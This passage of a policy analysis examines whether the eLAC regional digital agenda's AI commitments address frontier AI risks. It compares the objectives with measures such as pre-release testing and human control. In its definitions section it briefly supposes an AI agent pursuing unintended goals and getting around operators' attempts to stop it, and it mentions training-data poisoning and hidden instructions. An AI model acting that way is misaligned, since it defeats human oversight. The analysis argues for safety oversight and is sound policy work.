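The 2008 survey also gives some reason to doubt that European funding had pulled eLAC far from what local specialists wanted. Respondents' priorities, such as national digital strategies, access for vulnerable groups and technology in schools, closely matched the regional plans that ECLAC was supporting with EU money. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because many respondents moved in the same circles as the people who wrote the plans.

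Agreement between eLAC and a donor is weak evidence that the donor is steering eLAC. In São Paulo, Llinás Vargas told EFE that the region should diversify its technology suppliers and avoid depending on AI providers, as 24 Horas reported. European officials might welcome this advice because the largest AI providers are American and Chinese, but a Latin American government that buys most of its AI from abroad has its own reasons to want more than one supplier.

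Donors may have more influence over which objectives receive attention than over what the agenda contains. Two of the four working groups that Llinás Vargas listed in April 2026 were on AI and meaningful connectivity, the subjects of the EU dialogue. The list did not include a group on preventing cybercrime, which Pardo had mentioned in 2024, although the Caribbean group had taken up cybersecurity. Funding may have had nothing to do with this. But if most of the practical work was on objectives that donors funded, donors would in effect be setting eLAC's priorities, even if governments had written every objective. ECLAC could settle much of the question of donor influence by publishing who paid for each working group, course and tool, and how much.

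## Whether the AI commitments address frontier risks

eLAC has a working group on AI, and the agenda's name has included AI since December 2026. But governments that promise to deal with AI may be thinking of problems other than the dangers of the most capable systems. Nobody appears to have criticised eLAC in print for neglecting those dangers, so any such criticism has to rest on a reading of the agendas.

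### Three kinds of concern about AI

Frontier AI risk is the danger of severe harm from the most capable AI systems, through misuse or loss of human control. For example, a criminal with little training could get a model to find flaws in power grid software or help produce a dangerous virus. Humans would lose control if an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, pursued a goal its operators had not intended and got around their attempts to stop it. *António Guterres pide establecer un marco de cooperación* (Paez, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General warned in November 2026 that AI can behave in ways even its developers cannot anticipate.

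Governments in the region mostly use the term "AI ethics" to cover bias, privacy, transparency and rights. These problems can arise without a powerful model. A simple scoring formula that wrongly denies benefits to poor families raises most of them. AI for development aims to get more benefit from the technology, for instance by training engineers, helping small firms adopt AI or building data centres.

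One system can raise all three concerns. A hospital's chatbot may save nurses time, leak patients' records and run on a frontier model with an undiscovered flaw. But a measure that addresses one concern often does little about the others. For example, an audit that finds a model treats men and women equally won't show whether the model would help someone make a virus.

### The AI objectives of eLAC2026

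Six of the 38 objectives in eLAC2026, numbers 10 to 15, make up its part on innovation and AI. In Objective 10, which is mainly about ethics, governments promised guidelines and regulations that reduce bias and prioritize human rights, privacy and transparency, among other things.

Objectives 11, 12, 14 and 15 are about development. They cover uses of AI in health, education and industry; investment in research and training; the adoption of emerging technologies such as quantum computing; and the sharing of software, data and AI models. Objective 13, on international collaboration, is less clear, but it is more naturally read as being about development too. Governments agreed to take part in initiatives that shape AI "for the benefit of humanity", which could include work on severe risks, but they singled out talent, data, infrastructure and national strategies.

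By this count, one objective is mainly about ethics, five are mainly about development and none is mainly about frontier risk.

Objective 15 could conflict with frontier safety. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot recall it. This hardly matters for a small model that sorts tax forms, but it would matter for a very capable one, and governments did not distinguish between the two. The practical danger is small as long as governments in the region have no frontier models to share.

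### What "model security" could mean

In objective 10, governments promised regulations that are to include "ensuring model security". That phrase, which they did not define, is the best evidence that they had more than ethics in mind.

On a narrow reading, it is about information security, or protecting a model from theft and tampering. An attacker might slip false examples into the training data or hide instructions in a document the model will read. Even this reading has some bearing on frontier risk, because a thief who copies a frontier model can use it without its safeguards. But the companies that build these models keep them mostly outside the region, where Latin American regulators have little say over their security.

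On a broader reading, governments promised to ensure that models behave safely. This reading has some support because the English text ECLAC issued is a translation from Spanish, in which *seguridad* means both security and safety. The English wording may therefore be narrower than what the negotiators agreed. A government that wanted to require safety tests could reasonably cite objective 10.

The phrase is not a commitment on frontier risk under either reading. Governments specified no tests and no capability level at which stricter rules would begin. The phrase appears in a list with bias and inequality, and the same sentence ends by encouraging innovation and "regulatory flexibility". A ministry could issue a guideline on passwords for its AI systems and claim to have acted on model security, and the agenda would provide no basis for disputing that claim.

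### A check against frontier measures

Governments could have addressed severe risks elsewhere in the agenda or in different terms, so it is fairer to look for specific measures across all 38 objectives. The table covers five measures that are common in discussions of frontier safety.

| Measure | Closest commitment in eLAC2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "Ensuring model security" (objective 10) | Any mention of tests or of who would run them |
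| Incident reporting | Digital security policies (objective 4) | Any mention of reports, or of failures of AI systems |
| Safeguards against cyber and biological misuse | Protection of critical infrastructure (objective 4) | Limits on what models help users do; any mention of biological threats |
| Human control of AI systems | None | The whole measure |
| A public body able to evaluate models | Stronger digital institutions (objective 7); AI research and training (objective 12) | A mandate to evaluate models |

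The target for national cybersecurity strategies may do more against frontier risk than any of the AI objectives, although governments drew no connection between the two. Defences against hacking protect a hospital or a power grid whether or not the attacker had help from AI. The target's value depends on what the strategies contain. A strategy written with only human attackers in mind may assume that agencies have weeks to repair a known flaw, but an attacker with a capable model may need much less time to exploit it.

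Two further objectives deal with harm from digital technologies in general. Objective 28 covers harm to individuals, especially children and older people, and objective 29 covers disinformation and violent extremism. Both could apply to some misuse of AI, such as faked videos, but neither deals with the model features that make severe misuse possible.

The omission of human control from the agenda is harder to excuse as loose wording. Governments mentioned citizen oversight of public procurement, but they did not commit in any of the objectives to keeping people able to supervise, correct or shut down an AI system.

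### The index and the guide

The only AI target in eLAC2026 is to increase the number of "pioneers", the top group in the ILIA readiness index, from three countries to six. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces the index with ECLAC. According to Llinás Vargas, it covers enabling factors and the development and adoption of AI, as well as governance and regulation.

A country that scores well is well placed to use AI and perhaps to build some of it, but the score does not measure whether anyone has tested the models its banks and hospitals rely on. Wider adoption raises the score and also leaves the country more exposed if those models fail.

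The governance component could reward safety rules, but a combined score would weaken the incentive to adopt them. Suppose an index gives equal weight to enabling factors, adoption and governance, and a country needs an average of 60 out of 100 to be a pioneer. A country with scores of 75, 75 and 30 qualifies despite its weak governance. Another country, with 72, 72 and 30, averages 58. It could reach 60 by adopting AI testing rules that raised its governance score by six points, or by getting more firms to use chatbots until its adoption score rose by six. ILIA's real weights may differ, but any index that averages its components allows this substitution. A government that only wanted to meet the target would choose whichever option was cheaper.

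The AI working group's guide for public bodies at every level of government is more practical. Llinás Vargas presents it as a way to turn ethical principles into decisions that an agency can carry out, measure and audit. Each of its ten steps comes with guiding questions and a minimum set of documents the agency must produce. The guide also helps an agency judge whether it is mature enough for its planned project.

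A town hall that followed these steps would probably avoid some bad purchases, because it would have to define the problem first and consider solutions without AI. This helps guard against the most common failures, but it does less about frontier risk. The guide is for agencies that use AI, but the most dangerous misuse is likely to come from people who would never consult it. A town hall also could not find out by itself whether a model has dangerous abilities, since this takes specialists and often the developer's cooperation.

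The guide could still be an easy place to start. ECLAC and the working group could add two items to the documents that an agency must collect before it buys a system built on a frontier model: the developer's safety test results and a promise to report serious incidents. Agencies across the region would then ask suppliers for the same things, without a new law or treaty.

### eLAC2028 and digital sovereignty

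Press reports on eLAC2028 suggest that its emphasis has shifted within AI for development, with little sign of a move towards frontier safety. 24 Horas says the objectives are meant to improve the conditions for building AI infrastructure and to address the economic and social changes that AI brings. The telecommunications news site TeleSemana puts digital sovereignty in its headline, *América Latina adopta la agenda eLAC2028 con la soberanía digital* (2026). La Estrella de Panamá stresses the wish to move from merely consuming technology to producing value.

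Short news reports could easily leave out a clause on model safety, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence about the wording of the agenda. It is better evidence about priorities, because it fits the five documents ECLAC presented in São Paulo. Judging by their titles, these deal with capturing value from AI, the adoption of AI by firms, the follow-up of eLAC2026, digital skills and high-performance computing. In an October report, ECLAC and CENIA had urged the region to "advance in the appropriation" of AI to overcome the structural problems that hold back its development, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026). Delegates had an opportunity to raise severe risks in two of the eight conference sessions that Sociedad Noticias listed, one on AI governance and one on AI and democracy.

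Digital sovereignty has less to do with safety than the term suggests. Llinás Vargas told EFE that it means giving countries more capacity to decide, so that they can make informed technology purchases. He also said that countries should have some room to manage the data in data centres, rather than merely provide the land for them.

These aims are sensible, as is having several suppliers so that a ministry can switch when a model fails. But switching doesn't help if competing models have the same weakness, and keeping data under national control doesn't stop a criminal abroad from using a model against that country.

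The goals of digital sovereignty and AI safety overlap most on computing power. In eLAC2026, governments had already agreed to expand processing power for AI and to develop computing capacity "with a view to strengthening digital sovereignty", and Llinás Vargas now wants countries to work together on computing networks. Independent evaluation of capable models also requires computers and skilled staff. If governments reserved a small part of the new capacity for such evaluations, a regional team could run tests that hardly any small state could afford alone. But as the press describes them, the plans are about applications and income.

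### Is frontier risk eLAC's business?

There is a reasonable case for leaving frontier risks out of eLAC's AI commitments. Latin America and the Caribbean attract only 1.12% of global AI investment, according to ILIA figures in ABC Color's *Avance de la IA impulsa debate sobre soberanía digital durante la Asamblea* (2026). Almost all the companies that could test a frontier model before release are outside the region, and if a small country demanded tests, companies might not sell the product there.

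The region also has more immediate problems. ECLAC thinks it is caught in three "development traps" (low growth, high inequality and weak institutions), and its position paper for the 2024 conference focused on using digital technology and AI to escape them. *América Latina perde a chance de usar IA para superar armadilha* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that ECLAC complained after São Paulo that the region is wasting the chance to use AI against low productivity. A ministry with three people working on AI may do more good by helping clinics use AI than by studying loss of control.

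However, frontier models can harm countries that don't build them. According to the same ILIA figures, the region accounts for 14% of worldwide visits to AI tools. It has about 8% of the world's people, so its inhabitants visit these tools at nearly twice the average rate. Visits are a crude measure, because someone asking for a recipe counts as much as a hospital that relies on a model for diagnoses. Still, they suggest that the region depends on AI much more than its share of investment implies. People who don't use AI can also be victims of attacks that AI makes easier.

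The development argument is a good reason to keep frontier risk a small part of the agenda, but a weaker reason to leave it out entirely. Governments have never confined eLAC to growth, as its objectives on child safety and violent extremism show. A promise to share information about serious AI incidents would divert few resources from work on skills or connectivity.

Bargaining power is a better argument than exposure alone for using eLAC as the forum. A supplier can ignore one small country's request for test results more easily than a joint request from two dozen governments. Salazar Onfray (2026) argues in *La inteligencia artificial desde el Sur Global* that the region's voice in global AI governance will stay fragmented until its countries cooperate more closely. Llinás Vargas likewise wants them to speak "with a single voice" in international forums despite their ideological differences.

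It is unclear how much a joint request would influence suppliers. A large share of visits may not bring a large share of revenue, since many people use free versions. Suppliers would also have to believe that governments would act together if they refused, and eLAC gives them little reason to believe this because any government can drop out without penalty. Joint purchasing by a few large buyers, such as Brazil and Mexico, might be more persuasive than a declaration by 24 countries.

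### What other forums cover

Governments might reasonably leave severe risks to other forums if those forums dealt with them, but the two international statements on AI safety that some of the region's countries have joined are as non-binding as eLAC, and most of the region's 33 countries signed neither. Brazil and Chile signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Chile and Mexico joined a ministerial statement at the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024. Chile and Brazil are also eLAC's two most recent chairs, so unfamiliarity with the subject is unlikely to explain its absence from eLAC2026.

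The region's own ministerial process on AI, which UNESCO supports, has wider membership but focuses on AI ethics. Ministers and officials met in Santiago, then in Montevideo and then in the Dominican Republic, where delegates from more than 20 countries agreed on the Santo Domingo Declaration. They decided to set up a regional group of specialists on disinformation and AI, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*. If eLAC left frontier risk to this process, the subject could easily be left out of both.

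Barbados and the UN came closer to filling the gap on 23 November 2026, when they hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks at the summit. Paez reports that it would include concrete safety measures, criteria for evaluating and supervising advanced models, and transparency requirements. These overlap with several measures missing from eLAC2026. La Nación's *¿Un mecanismo global para frenar los riesgos de la inteligencia artificial?* reports that Guterres asked member states to create the framework within a year.

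The year Guterres proposed falls within the term of eLAC2028, and the region's 33 countries hold about a sixth of the seats in the UN General Assembly. If the Santiago rules still apply, the Presiding Officers can speak for eLAC there after consulting all the members. Brazil, as the new chair, could use this power to seek a common position on evaluating advanced models and reporting incidents before the UN negotiations end.
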